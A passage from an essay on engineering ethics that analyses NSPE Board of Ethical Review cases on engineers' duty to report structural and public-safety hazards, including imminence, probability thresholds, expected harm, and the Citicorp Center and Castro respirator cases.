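The house ruling also looks odd beside the barn case, since both roofs might fail under snow. NSPE wanted the barn's former owner to give the town supervisor a written deadline if nothing happened within a reasonable time. A family is likely to spend far more time in a house than in a barn, yet the Board did not give Engineer C a deadline or explain what to do if the attorney refused to listen.

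The most likely explanation is that Engineer C had a client, and therefore confidences to keep, whereas nobody had hired the barn's former owner to judge the extension. The Board began its discussion of 03-3 with the conflict between public safety and confidentiality, which supports this reading. If it is right, the lack of an imminent threat protected Owner X's confidences too, at least for a while.

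### Three meanings of "imminent"

"Imminent" can describe three situations. The harm may be near in time, as when a cracking beam will give way within days. It may depend on an uncertain trigger, as when a roof could stand for years in dry weather but would fall under the first heavy snow. Or it may be so close that a warning will soon come too late for people to repair the structure or get out.

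Boso (2024), in *Ethical Responsibility*, described a real case in which these meanings diverged. Cracks appeared in the walls of a new house soon after a woman and her two children moved in. Engineers for the builder and the warranty company blamed settlement at one corner. In August 2013, the owner's own engineer wrote that time was "now critical" to the family's safety, but recommended repairs and did not tell the family to leave.

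Boso, a forensic engineer working for the owner's attorney, inspected the house in May 2014 and found that it stood in an active landslide. Water from a natural spring had soaked the soil, which was pushing the front foundation wall backward through the house. That night, the forecast predicted an inch and a half of rain. Boso asked himself what would happen if that much rain fell, if the water main in the street broke, or if the frame of the house gave way, and found the answers "terrifying." The next morning he warned the attorney, and the family moved out as soon as the attorney told them.

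By Boso's account, the house moved more than another inch and a half over the following year but did not collapse, and it was eventually demolished. Boso had called collapse probable, meaning a chance above 50 percent, but he gave no period, so we can't check the estimate against what happened. The warning was still sound, because a landslide of that kind can start without notice and push a house downhill in seconds, too quickly for anyone to warn the family.

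The slope was already unstable before the forecast, but the forecast made Boso consider how little time the family might have. The owner's engineer could have considered the same thing nine months earlier. The family lived in the house throughout those months, and it was partly luck that the house did not collapse.

Of the three meanings, the last useful warning should matter most to an engineer deciding when to report. A report is meant to let somebody prevent the harm, and whether they can depends on how long prevention takes. Suppose a roof is likely to fail in three months. If a carpenter can brace it in an afternoon, the engineer has time to persuade the owner. But if the roof needs four months of work, the engineer is already late and should be talking to an official about closing the building.

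Imminence matters mainly because it usually leaves little time to act. When the harm depends on an uncertain trigger, such as heavy snow this winter, the chance of that trigger is part of the probability of harm. An engineer who has already allowed for it should not count it again as a lack of imminence, but still needs to know how much notice the trigger will give. Forecasters can usually predict a snowstorm a few days ahead, which is enough time to leave a house but not to rebuild its roof. An aftershock may give no notice, so a warning about the earthquake-damaged bridge had to come at once.

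This approach can require engineers to report a hazard many years before the harm is expected. If a dam will probably last another 15 years but would take 20 to replace, a warning was needed five years ago for the replacement to be ready in time. Somebody should therefore be told now, but the report could be a letter to the dam's owner, and the valley would not need to be evacuated immediately.

### Can the Board's slower approach be right?

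The best defense of the Board's decision in 03-3 starts with its narrow scope. The Board ruled out only a duty to report immediately, and did not excuse Engineer C from acting. The owner already knew about the danger and could act on it. Engineer C had made only a cursory inspection and had then offered to sell the owner a design for the repairs, so the owner might reasonably have suspected a sales pitch. A second opinion would address both the cursory inspection and that suspicion. It could also persuade the owner to fix the roof without an official's help, whereas Engineer C could not withdraw a report once an official had it.

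Snow also differs from bridge traffic in having a season and a forecast. The City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Existing Building Code* prints a model definition of a dangerous building that makes a similar distinction, though the city appears to have struck it out of its own rules. The definition includes buildings with a significant risk of collapse under routine loads, but it counts snow, wind and other environmental loads only "when such loads are imminent." Snow would not make Engineer C's roof dangerous under this definition in July, but routine loads would make the rotten bridge dangerous on any day when log trucks crossed it.

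Boso's own rule lacks this distinction. He concluded that whenever an engineer decides that a structure is at risk, the engineer must also tell people to leave. The rule suited a house on a moving hillside, but it would require Engineer C to tell people to leave in the middle of summer, when the owner still had months to repair the roof.

The defense works only if the slower approach has a deadline. Suppose heavy snow is possible from December 1, the repairs take six weeks including plans and permits, and an official needs three weeks to inspect the roof and order the work. Engineer C would have to report the roof by September 29. If the inspection was on June 1, Engineer C would have nearly four months to talk to the attorney and get a second opinion. If it was in October, Engineer C should go to the official right away, and the family may have to move out whenever snow is forecast.

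The Board did not give the month in 03-3. Several weeks had already passed without repairs, so its advice could be sensible or dangerously slow depending on the season. Engineer C can't safely rely on warning the owner the day before a storm, because the owner has told the engineer to stay away and may not answer the phone. The deadline should allow some margin, and Engineer C should tell the attorney the date at their first meeting. The Board asked for something similar in the barn case, so it could have done so here without a new principle.

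In 07-3, the Board at least required a report if the manufacturer did not act within a reasonable time. Winter was a few months away, so that time had to end early enough for someone to strengthen the roof, or at least keep people out of the building when heavy snow was due. A manufacturer that had already refused to act also deserved less time than one hearing about the problem for the first time.

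Time matters differently in 13-9, because the settlement sealed the reports permanently. A client who refuses to let Engineer A publish this year has no obvious reason to agree next year. Meanwhile, other engineers may be designing structures with the same flaw, and a warning would be most useful to them before construction starts. The Board's exception for an "imminent or urgent threat" may cover this concern, since a problem can be urgent because it takes a long time to correct, but the Board did not define the phrase. A distant collapse can justify giving the client longer to agree to a paper, but permanent silence would need a different reason, such as a minor flaw or weak evidence that other structures share it.

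## How likely the failure must be

The Board never gives a probability at which an engineer must report a hazard. It describes likelihood in words such as "high," "almost certain" and "reasonably likely." Some opinions contain figures, such as a 100-year storm surge, but those describe what a structure should withstand.

### Frozen pipes and a leaking heater

The case of the sprinkler pipes in the unheated garage is Case 21-10, which the Board approved in June 2022. NSPE's *Protecting Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2022) explains that the builder added the sprinklers because the city had started requiring them in homes less than eight feet apart, including homes still under construction. The engineer who noticed the pipes had credentials in fire protection.

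The Board compared the pipes with two hazards that would clearly have put people at risk: frayed, sparking wires and a water heater with a displaced collar, "almost certain to be releasing carbon monoxide." Frozen pipes would directly cause only a flood and a broken sprinkler system.

A death is much less likely than a flood because it also requires a fire. Suppose, for illustration, that the pipes have a 60 percent chance of freezing and bursting this winter, that the house has a 1 in 300 chance of a serious fire before anyone repairs the pipes, and that working sprinklers would save a life in 1 in 50 such fires. The chance of a flood is 60 percent, but the chance that someone dies because the pipes froze is 0.6 × 1/300 × 1/50, or 1 in 25,000.

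In its conclusion, the Board set a separate test for each harm. The engineer must warn the owner about property damage if its probability is "high" and the likely amount "significant." For an "imminent risk" to life, it is enough that the engineer reasonably believes frozen pipes would disable the sprinklers. That test leaves out the chance of a freeze or a fire.

In its discussion, the Board had more cautiously called the danger to life a "potential risk" and based the duty to warn on the engineer's role as the owner's faithful agent and on III.1.b, the rule about unsuccessful projects. The discussion and the conclusion differ on whether the risk to life was imminent. Under both, the engineer should first warn the homeowner, so the difference would matter mainly if the homeowner ignored the warning. The city presumably required sprinklers in closely spaced homes because fire can spread between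 them, so an imminent risk might also threaten the neighbors, whom the Board did not mention.

### Floods that may be decades away

In NSPE Case 18-9, a developer planning homes near a coast, in an area with no building code, hired Engineer A to assess the risk from storms and rising seas. Using new weather data and a recent algorithm, Engineer A concluded that the homes should be built to the level of a projected 100-year storm surge, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. The developer refused because of the cost.

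The Board saw an "apparent substantial risk to life and property" that outweighed the savings. It told Engineer A to keep trying to persuade the developer and to withdraw if that failed. It also said the engineer should "consider" contacting local officials, but only to argue for better building codes across the region. The Board listed II.1.a among the relevant rules but did not explain why the developer's refusal, which overruled the engineer and endangered life, did not require a report to an authority. Perhaps the Board thought no official could stop the project without a code to enforce.

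A small yearly chance of failure adds up over the decades that people live in a house, as it did for the roof with a 2 percent yearly chance of collapse. If a failure has probability p each year, the chance of getting through t years without one is (1 − p)^t, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^t. A 100-year surge has a 26 percent chance of occurring within 30 years. If the developer builds only to the level of a 20-year surge, the sea has a 79 percent chance of exceeding that level in the same period. The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one year's weather doesn't affect the next. Rising seas would increase both percentages.

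A later NSPE opinion, Case 21-2, which cites 18-9, concerns a developer who needed a better road across a tidal marsh to reach a planned health care facility. The design replaced a small culvert with a bridge that would let more water through. Local rules required designing for a 25-year freshwater storm and did not account for future changes in climate. Engineer A thought the project might make some homes upstream uninhabitable a decade or more early, and proposed a costly study of the flood risk to 20 homes. The client told the engineer to go ahead without the study unless regulators asked for it.

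The Board described likelihood in several ways in this case, and they are hard to reconcile. Engineers must consider future effects that are "reasonably likely and significant." The outcome might have been different if Engineer A had been comfortable predicting that serious effects were "unlikely." But under the Board's conclusion, an engineer who is "reasonably certain" of harm must describe the concern in a report for regulators and the public if the client refuses the study. A 40 percent chance of flooding is neither unlikely nor reasonably certain. The engineer may also need the study to become reasonably certain. In its discussion, the Board avoids this problem by telling the engineer to propose disclosing a "potential concern" and to withdraw if the client rejects both the study and the disclosure.

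NSPE's *Balancing Client Directives and Public Welfare*, Case 24-01, also does not specify how likely the harm must be. An engineer had "qualitatively" estimated the risk that stormwater from a development would reach a community's drinking water, and the client refused to pay for more protection. The Board held that the engineer could not continue on those terms after the concerns "were quantified," although nobody in the case had calculated a probability.

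### A tower with a secret flaw

The danger in Case 98-9, NSPE's *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/Client Request For Secrecy*, was unlikely to cause harm in any given week, but it threatened thousands of people. Engineer A had designed an innovative structure for a large commercial building. After people had moved in, he found an omission in his calculations that meant the building could collapse in "severe, but not unusual" wind. A collapse might also set off a "domino" effect across a much larger area.

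Engineer A told the architect and the client. They and the city engineer, Engineer B, agreed on repairs that would take a few months. They also arranged to monitor storms and drew up a plan to evacuate the building and its neighborhood if necessary.

The client and the architect wanted to keep all of this secret and have crews work in the evenings, when the building was empty. Engineer B was concerned that the office workers had a right to know, but the client and the architect argued that an announcement might cause panic. Engineer A was confident in the repairs and thought the evacuation plan had a reasonable chance of success, and both engineers kept the secret.

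The Board praised Engineer A for reporting the error promptly and designing the repair, but held that both engineers had acted unethically by staying silent. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim, but not that it justified withholding critical information from thousands of people for months, with only "an untested evacuation plan" to protect them. The Board said Engineer A should have told the client and the architect that he would inform the authorities unless they immediately made and carried out a plan to do so themselves. It suggested that lawyers and a public relations firm could help them avoid a panic.

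Engineer A had already told one public official, Engineer B. The Board acknowledged that a city engineer might count as an appropriate authority, but "given the magnitude of the situation" it wanted both engineers to press for public protection and notify higher authorities. It also cited the duty that arises when somebody overrules an engineer's judgment, although the stated facts do not show that Engineer A objected to the secrecy.

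The Board came closest to stating a probability when it called the wind "severe, but not unusual." It did not ask how often such a wind blows or how likely one was to occur before the repairs ended.

### Citicorp Center

Case 98-9 closely resembles events in 1978 at Citicorp Center, a 59-story tower in Manhattan. NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026) describes the case as hypothetical and "not a direct account" of those events. However, Kremer, citing messages from an NSPE official and a Board member, reported in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* that a 1996 magazine article about the tower had helped prompt the Board to take up the case.

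*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) made public a structural flaw in New York's Citicorp tower. Its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, had placed the tower on four nine-story columns, one at the middle of each side, because a church occupied a corner of the site. In June 1978, a student's phone call led him to check the effect of diagonal winds, which push on two sides at once. He calculated that they raised the force in some of the tower's diagonal braces by 40 percent. A few weeks earlier, he had learned that the builder had joined the braces with bolts instead of the stronger welds in his design.

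Diagonal wind increased the load on the bolts by 160 percent. Wind pulls on a joint while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts carry only the difference. Suppose a head-on wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, leaving 25 for the bolts. A diagonal wind pulls with 140, but the weight still presses with 75, so the bolts carry 65. LeMessurier's New York team had also left out a standard safety margin by treating the braces as trusses instead of columns.

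At the end of July, LeMessurier combined wind-tunnel results with New York weather records. He concluded that a 16-year storm, one with a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in any year, could tear apart the weakest joint and bring down the tower. The tower had a tuned mass damper, a 410-ton block of concrete that reduced its swaying, and with the damper running it would take a 55-year storm to bring the tower down. But the damper needed electricity, which might fail in a major storm, so Leslie Robertson, an engineer who advised on the crisis, refused to count on it.

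Welders worked at night from August to October, covering more than 200 joints with steel plates. On September 1, Hurricane Ella was heading for New York. LeMessurier reported that crews had fixed the most critical joints and that the tower could survive a 200-year storm with the damper running. The hurricane then veered out to sea. After the repairs, the tower could withstand a 700-year storm even without the damper.

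LeMessurier told city officials the whole truth on August 8, but Citicorp told the public in a press release that its engineers "have assured us that there is no danger." LeMessurier had given the bank the basis for a cover story, new data suggesting slightly stronger winds. Kremer found newspaper reports from the time in which a Citicorp executive said that the building could already withstand a 100-year wind. Meanwhile, a secret evacuation plan covered 156 city blocks.

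### The chance of collapse during the repairs

The repairs took about three months. If the chance of collapse is 1 in 16 a year, the chance over a quarter of a year is 1 − (15/16)^0.25, or about 1.6 percent. The same formula gives the other figures below, using the storm strengths that Morgenstern reported and assuming that storms that strong would bring the tower down.

| State of the tower | Storm at its limit | Chance in a year | Chance in three months | Chance in 50 years |
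|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs, damper off | 16-year | 6.3% | 1.6% | 96% |
| Before repairs, damper on | 55-year | 1.8% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Critical joints fixed, damper on | 200-year | 0.5% | 0.1% | 22% |
| After repairs, damper off | 700-year | 0.1% | 0.04% | 7% |

On these figures, the tower would probably have fallen within 50 years without repairs, so it clearly needed them. It was harder to decide whether to warn the people inside, because they would probably have been safe for three months without a warning.

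The 1.6 percent figure is a rough guide because it spreads the danger evenly over the year, while the repairs took place during the hurricane season. If half of a year's danger fell in those three months, the chance would be about 3 percent. On the other hand, the damper had worked well all year, and the welders started with the most important joints.

Sources also differ on what "1 in 16" refers to. ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp tower* (2025), a review of a recent book, gives it as the yearly chance of collapse without the damper, and puts the chance with the damper at 1 in 50. An article in Architectural Record instead gives 1 in 16 as the chance of failure once diagonal winds exceed 70 miles per hour and the damper has lost power. That would be a much smaller danger. If such a wind and a power failure coincided once every ten years, the yearly chance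 of collapse would be 1 in 160.

### Later doubts about the wind loads

The 1 in 16 figure may have been far too high. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) used modern methods to analyze a building much like Citicorp Center, with pressure data from 500 points on a wind-tunnel model. They found that diagonal winds put 20 to 30 percent less demand on the main columns and diagonal braces than head-on winds did. But their model stood alone in open terrain, and they did not have a complete set of Citicorp Center's blueprints.

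Duthinh (2020), in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads*, examined results from the original wind-tunnel tests, which had included the surrounding buildings. Duthinh argued that LeMessurier had treated a diagonal wind as two head-on winds, both at full strength at once, which would double the stress in some braces. The forces on the two sides do not peak together. Under a current US standard, designers combine them at 75 percent of full strength. In a brace that both winds stress equally, the stress is still one and a half times that from a single head-on wind, so the standard alone doesn't show that diagonal winds were harmless.

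*Blown Away*, an article by Duthinh for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes that strengthening the braces "would have been unnecessary" if the tower was safe in head-on winds. But if LeMessurier's team left out a standard safety margin, the bolts may have been too weak for those winds as well. The new work gives good reason to doubt the 1 in 16 figure but does not provide another estimate.

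### Expected harm

An engineer can compare a likely danger to a few people with an unlikely danger to many by calculating the expected harm of each, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by the number of people it would affect. Suppose 5,000 people work in a tower with a 1.6 percent chance of collapse during its repairs, and four people live in a house whose roof has a 30 percent chance of falling in this winter. If either collapse would kill everyone inside, the expected number of deaths is 80 in the tower and 1.2 in the house. The roof is almost 19 times as likely to fail as the tower, but the tower's expected harm is about 67 times as great.

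More realistic assumptions narrow the gap. If the office workers are in the tower for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, and a storm is equally likely at any hour, the expected number of deaths falls to about 24. If an evacuation would also get 90 percent of the workers out in time, it falls to 2.4, which is still twice the figure for the house. These figures exclude the neighbors, and Kremer cites a Red Cross estimate that up to 200,000 people could have died if Citicorp Center had collapsed.

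Expected harm combines the probability of a harm with its size. It helps explain why the Board was so strict in 98-9, why it demanded more for the rotten bridge than for the barn, and why it required only a warning to the homeowner about the frozen pipes.

The Board's test in 21-2 requires an effect to be both "reasonably likely" and "significant," so it treats likelihood and severity separately instead of combining them in this way. A 1.6 percent chance of collapse would fail the first requirement, however many people were inside. Applied strictly to the tower, that wording could excuse the engineers the Board condemned in 98-9.

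Case 18-9 is also hard to explain by expected harm. Suppose 500 people live in the coastal development, the developer builds to a 20-year level, and one resident in 100 dies if the sea exceeds it. The chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 0.79, so even counting only one flood, the expected number of deaths is 0.79 × 5, or about four. That is more than in the house with the weak roof, yet the Board was satisfied if the engineer withdrew, which protects nobody if the developer hires another engineer.

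### Consent, fairness and unreliable estimates

Minimizing expected harm could sometimes favor secrecy. Suppose the evacuation plan leaves 2.4 expected deaths in the tower. Telling the public might reduce that to 1 but cause a panic that adds 2. The total would be 3, so saying nothing would be safer. LeMessurier later defended the cover story in roughly this way, telling an MIT audience that "white lies at this point are entirely moral."

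Kremer objected that secrecy denied people their autonomy. The Board later gave a similar reason in NSPE's *Temporary Shelter Design*, Case 25-3. An engineer had designed cheap shelters for disaster victims to use for six to nine months. The nonprofit that commissioned them planned to house families in them for two to three years in a humid area, where mold could grow and the structures might eventually fail. It refused to tell the families about these risks, saying that "something is better than nothing."

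The Board cited 98-9 and replied that the occupants "could decide for themselves if they are properly informed." Use beyond the time limit would require their informed consent. The engineer had done enough by putting the limit on drawings that went to the local authorities, but had to withdraw if the nonprofit kept refusing to tell the families or would not seek a better design. The nonprofit may well have been right that most families would choose a moldy shelter over none, but a family with an asthmatic child might choose differently, and no family can make that choice without knowing about the mold.

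An error in the probability also changes the expected harm by the same factor. If LeMessurier's estimate was ten times too high, the expected deaths fall from 80 to 8, still far more than in the house. The two would be equal only if his estimate was about 67 times too high. An engineer can therefore sometimes act on a poor estimate, because a wide range of figures would lead to the same decision. The choice is harder when lives are at risk either way. In the case of the earthquake-damaged bridge, NSPE weighed a possible collapse against the harm from delaying relief supplies by four hours, but gave no estimate of either.

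Adding up expected harm also ignores who bears it. In NSPE's *Sustainable Development and Resilient Infrastructure*, Case 24-5, a city hired Engineer K to design flood protection for a growing urban area. Engineer K found that a cheap concrete floodwall could send water into a nearby underserved community under "low-probability but high-volume conditions." Restoring wetlands instead would cost more and take years to work fully. Engineer K explained the risk at a city council meeting, but the city chose the wall and left the risk unaddressed because addressing it would cause more delay and such a flood was unlikely.

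If the wall prevents far more flooding than it causes, it reduces the total expected harm. But it puts new risk on people it isn't meant to protect. The Board cited the Code's rule on treating people fairly and suggested combining the wall with some protection for the community. But once the city had decided, the Board held that Engineer K had to follow the decision and continue the design, since voters could hold the officials accountable. The Board did not ask how low the probability was or how many people lived in the water's path.

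## How much the engineer must know

An engineer who has only noticed a crack may not know how likely it is to hurt anyone. The Board considered an engineer in roughly this position in Case 97-13, which concerns a bridge wall that had already failed once.

### The defect in the bridge wall

Three months before a public agency was due to start overhauling a bridge, a police officer lost control of his patrol car on it and hit its side wall. The wall gave way, and the officer died when the car fell into the river.

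The agency's main consultant, VWX, had hired Engineer A, a civil engineer, only to look for pavement damage. While inspecting the bridge, he noticed what seemed to be an older defect in the wall, near the crash site, and suspected that it had contributed to the failure. He wrote this in his notes and told VWX, which told the agency. The agency then asked him, through VWX, to leave the defect out of his final report because it was outside his scope of work. He agreed, kept his notes and told no other authority.

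In NSPE's *Duty To Report Unrelated Information Observed During Rendering Of Services*, the Board found that the pavement inspector had acted ethically. It compared him with the engineer in Case 89-7, who had a duty to break a client's confidence. The inspector had stronger reasons to report in three respects: nobody had told him anything in confidence, he had apparently signed no confidentiality agreement, and somebody had already died. The Board still asked less of him because the possible defect was "merely a matter of speculation and surmise," and it wrote that the case had to hinge on this point.

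The Board called his view speculation because he had only looked at the wall and nothing in the facts showed that he had expertise in structures. VWX had overall responsibility for the project and was far better placed to know the bridge's history and judge what the defect meant. The Board thought that including a guess in the final report could "unnecessarily inflame the situation." Going straight to another authority would have been an overreaction that could damage the reputations of the client and the agency.

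The Board approved of the engineer's telling the client and keeping a record, and said that he must never alter his field notes. He still had to follow through to see that the agency took the right action, and to consider alternatives if it didn't. He could ethically stay silent toward other authorities only if the agency corrected the problem "within a relatively short period of time," which the Board did not define. The coming overhaul gave the agency a convenient chance to fix the wall, but another car could have hit it before then.

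The Board seems to have confused two beliefs. Engineer A saw an apparent defect in the wall, and he guessed that it had helped to cause the officer's death. The guess matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame. But the next driver's safety depends on whether the wall can stop a car, and it had recently failed to stop one, so somebody should have checked it even if the cause of the crash was uncertain.

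In his final report, Engineer A could have stated, without speculating, where the apparent defect was, that he had not evaluated it, and that a structural engineer should. Section II.3.a of the Code requires reports to include "all relevant and pertinent information," and the Board listed that section without explaining why the defect could be left out. The agency already knew about the defect in the wall, but a later consultant would not learn about it from the report. The agency may also have wanted to avoid blame for the death, a possibility the Board did not discuss.

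### Doubts that did not excuse silence

In Case 89-7, a client selling his apartment building "as is" hired an engineer to investigate only its structure and write a confidential report. The structure was sound, but the client confided that the building had electrical and mechanical defects. The engineer worked in neither field but warned the client that the defects could injure the occupants. He mentioned the conversation briefly in his report and told no outsider. The Board held in NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989) that his silence was unethical.

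As far as we know, this engineer never examined the wiring, and he might not have been able to judge it if he had. But a seller has a strong incentive to deny that a building is defective, so the client's admission was strong evidence even to someone outside the field. The Board didn't make this argument in 1989, when its main concern was confidentiality, but in 97-13 it contrasted the client's admission of "serious code violations" with the pavement inspector's guess.

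The engineer in Case 92-6 had grounds for suspicion but no admission or test result. A field technician at an environmental firm had sampled drums on a client's land. From experience, he thought analysis would most likely show hazardous waste, which would legally require notice to federal and state authorities. His supervisor, Engineer B, told him to document the samples and do nothing more. Because the client gave the firm other business, Engineer B told the client only that the drums held "questionable material" and suggested removing them. The client had another firm take them away.

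NSPE's Board called this a "subterfuge." Engineer B's suspicion was enough to oblige him to tell the client openly that the drums might contain hazardous material and to recommend an analysis. The Board did not expect him to report untested drums to the authorities.

The engineer who examined the burned beam in 17-3 had much better evidence. NSPE describes a 15-foot beam that carried a bedroom, a wall and a significant part of the roof. The beam first looked too light to him. He then measured the areas of roof, floor and wall it supported and calculated whether it was strong enough. Suppose it supported 200 square feet of floor and roof, with a design load of 50 pounds per square foot. It would have to carry 10,000 pounds, and another engineer could check that figure against the strength of a beam of that size, which isn't possible with an impression that the beam looks light.

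The engineer had weaker evidence about the other houses. He knew that they shared the design, but there is no record in the facts that he inspected any of their beams, and the builder might have used heavier ones. In his report, he raised only the "possibility" of the same fault elsewhere. The Board still required him to warn officials and homeowners. An engineer can therefore have a duty to warn without inspecting every house when a sound calculation and a common design both suggest the same danger.

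In Case 18-5, Engineer A worked in quality control at Boilco, a boiler manufacturer that had switched to a cheaper foreign supplier of valves and electric switches. His tests showed that the new parts were inferior and "could be unsafe." He rejected the first shipment, but his supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him. When he took the matter to senior management, the supervisor fired him for insubordination. He then described the danger to a federal agency, and NSPE's Board held that he was justified in doing so.

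The Board had only been asked whether contacting the agency was ethical, so the opinion doesn't establish that the Boilco engineer had to do it. The Board retold 97-13 at length but didn't compare the evidence in the two cases. The Boilco engineer had tested the parts for his job, while the pavement inspector had glanced at a wall outside his assignment. Instead, the Board treated the Boilco engineer's firing as a sign that his report was justified. The firing suggested that Boilco would not fix the problem, but it was not evidence that the valves would fail.

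| Case | Basis for the engineer's belief | What the Board required or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 97-13 | A look at the wall | Tell the client, keep the notes and see that the agency acts |
| 92-6 | A technician's experience | Tell the client about the suspicion and recommend a test |
| 89-7 | The client's admission | Report to the public authorities |
| 18-5 | Product tests | A report to a federal agency, after trying management |
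| 17-3 | A calculation for one house and a shared design | Tell officials, homeowners and their association |

### Engineers outside their field

The engineer's lack of expertise counted heavily against him in Case 08-10, NSPE's *Public Welfare* opinion on an infant respirator. A colleague at MedTech, a medical equipment company, asked Engineer A to look at the device. Engineer A was not an expert on respirators, but he concluded that a relief valve "may have been incorrectly placed," which could expose an infant's lungs to dangerously high pressure. He told a manager. A month later nothing had changed, and hundreds of new respirators were on the market. When the manager replied that a design team was still looking into it, Engineer A said he would have to report the matter to a federal regulator unless the company acted promptly.

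The Board held that Engineer A's threat was unethical. He had not taken part in the design and might lack important information, while the people investigating presumably understood respirators. He should have found out what they were doing, then tried other channels inside the company, and considered going outside it only if those failed.

The facts closely resemble those of a real case that Unger describes in *Salvador Castro*. Castro, a senior engineer in biomedical devices, checked an infant respirator for a colleague in 1995 and found a misplaced relief valve. He told a manager, but months later nobody had fixed the problem, and the company seemed ready to cover it up. Castro said he would report it to the Food and Drug Administration, and the company fired him in March 1996. Another engineer with long experience in the field checked Castro's claim at Unger's request and found it "clearly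 valid." A hospital physician had also noticed the defect. In 2001 Castro received an award for his service to the public.

Unger (1999) had also written a fictional version in *IEEE Cases 1999*, set at a company called MedTech, in which the valve "was incorrectly placed." In the Board's version, the valve only may have been misplaced, and the engineer is not an expert. The Board therefore considered a suspected defect rather than a known one, and did not rule against an engineer with Castro's evidence. But a person in that position can't yet know which version is true.

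Castro was right, but one example does not show that non-expert engineers usually are. The better objection to Case 08-10 is that the Board gave the MedTech engineer no deadline while more respirators were reaching hospitals. He had also only told the manager that he would report the problem if the company did nothing, a warning the Board has required other engineers to give. In Case 96-8, NSPE's *Peer Review* opinion, an engineer reviewing another firm's work under a confidentiality agreement found designs that "may be" in violation of safety codes. The Board told the reviewer to ask the designer for clarification immediately. If they could not resolve the matter, the reviewer had to tell the designer that the only alternative was to inform the authorities. It's hard to see why such a warning is a duty for the reviewer but an unethical threat from the MedTech engineer, unless the Board assumed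 that the reviewer knew the field and thought the MedTech engineer should have asked more questions first.

Inexperience can even be a reason to pass on more information. In Case 21-12, from NSPE's *Duty to Report*, an unlicensed engineer intern in a state bridge program discovered that an inspector had missed a plainly visible defect for at least five years. The intern told the supervising engineer about the defect but not its history. The Board held the omission unethical. It noted that five years without change might have made the defect less urgent, but the intern was not yet qualified to decide whether the history mattered. The same reasoning supports the pavement inspector's decision to tell VWX what he had seen, but it fits less well with his decision to leave it out of his report.

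### When engineers disagree

In Case 65-12, Company A had designed machinery that Company B was to build. Company B's engineers found what they considered miscalculations that might endanger anyone near the equipment. Company A replied that its engineers thought the design was safe, and Company B's managers ordered their engineers to proceed.

NSPE's Board called this "an apparent honest difference of opinion" and suggested sending the dispute to impartial experts, such as a technical society in the field. Until Company B's engineers were satisfied that the machinery was safe, they had to refuse to work on it, even if they lost their jobs.

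Disagreement among competent engineers is itself evidence. Suppose Company B's engineers start out 80 percent sure that the machine is dangerous. When they learn that another qualified team has checked the design and disagrees, they should become less sure, perhaps 50 percent. But a 50 percent chance that the machine could kill a bystander is still far too high for them to build it. An outside review would cost little by comparison and might bring their estimate close to 0 or 100 percent.

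The Board let the engineers refuse the work based on their own opinion, probably because refusing doesn't break confidentiality or publicly accuse anyone. Refusing protects bystanders only if Company B can't find someone else to do the work. In its discussion, the Board interpreted the Code as also requiring engineers to notify the proper authority, but its conclusion mentions only the employer and the independent experts. The Board did not explain what the engineers should do if Company A rejected the experts.

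The Board relied on this 1965 opinion again in 2025, in the temporary shelter case. It cited the opinion for the view that a disagreement between engineers should not override concerns about public safety, and Case 22-5 for the view that clearly reporting an unresolved risk to the appropriate authorities is enough.

In Case 16-10, an engineer and an employer disagreed about whether they had enough evidence. A new consumer product had passed the company's standard safety tests, but Engineer A noticed inconsistent performance and asked for new tests. The company refused because of the cost and delay, and Engineer A later resigned. A year afterward, a government agency announced a hearing on safety standards for such products.

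NSPE's Board thought the company's refusal was "not unreasonable," since Engineer A had no clear evidence of danger and no standard yet covered the product. It still wrote that Engineer A should take a "good faith belief" in a danger to the agency for investigation. A good faith belief need only be sincere, and an engineer can sincerely believe something on very little evidence. This low standard makes some sense here because the agency could investigate for itself and was already asking for information. It would make less sense if the engineer wanted the agency to ban the product immediately.

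### Warning the public

A public warning is harder to correct than a question to the designer. In Case 88-7, a large city newspaper paid a renowned structural engineer a nominal sum to visit a state bridge under construction. She looked at it for one day and wrote a report that described potential problems in very general terms and proposed further testing. The newspaper then published a series of articles alleging major safety problems, along with misconduct and incompetence by the engineers, the contractors and the highway department. She later told state investigators that she had not meant the report to be conclusive.

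NSPE's *Public Criticism of Bridge Safety* allows an engineer to give a professional opinion in public only with "adequate knowledge" of the facts and clear expertise. The engineer in this case had the expertise, but the Board did not say whether one day of observation gave her adequate knowledge. It found that taking the job was not unethical, provided she required the newspaper to disclose her fee. It also expected engineers to take reasonable steps to have their opinions reported accurately and in context. She could have stated at the start of her report that one day's observation could not show whether the bridge was safe. The newspaper might have ignored that statement, but readers could later have compared her report with the articles.

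The Board was harsher in Case 25-5. Engineer T, a social media influencer with an engineering following, informally looked over parts of a bridge project at a public meeting and believed the design was unsafe. Engineer T then suggested in a video that "any competent engineer" would know better, and viewers questioned the bridge's safety in hundreds of comments. The design firm learned about the video from a client.

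In NSPE's *Social Media Criticism*, the Board held that Engineer T's video about the bridge was unethical. It reasoned that even a qualified structural engineer could not learn enough at an open house to conclude that the bridge was unsafe. It said Engineer T should have contacted the firm first and gone to the authorities if "a detailed review" confirmed the concern and the firm would not listen. But Engineer T would probably need the firm's calculations for such a review, and the firm could refuse to share them. The Board's conclusion is more flexible than its reasoning, since it allows Engineer T to take a safety concern to the firm "and/or" the appropriate agency. An agency could obtain the calculations even if Engineer T couldn't.

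One member, David Kish, dissented. The published opinion ends with what appears to be his dissent, which argues that the Code did not apply because nothing showed that Engineer T was speaking as anything but a member of the public. It adds that the Board would probably have given Engineer T the benefit of the doubt if the same criticism had appeared in a letter to a newspaper. The majority has the better argument on whether the Code applied, because Engineer T had built an audience on engineering and appealed to what competent engineers know. The dissent is right that the video format alone does not call for better evidence, though a video may need it because it can reach far more people, with no editor to check it first.

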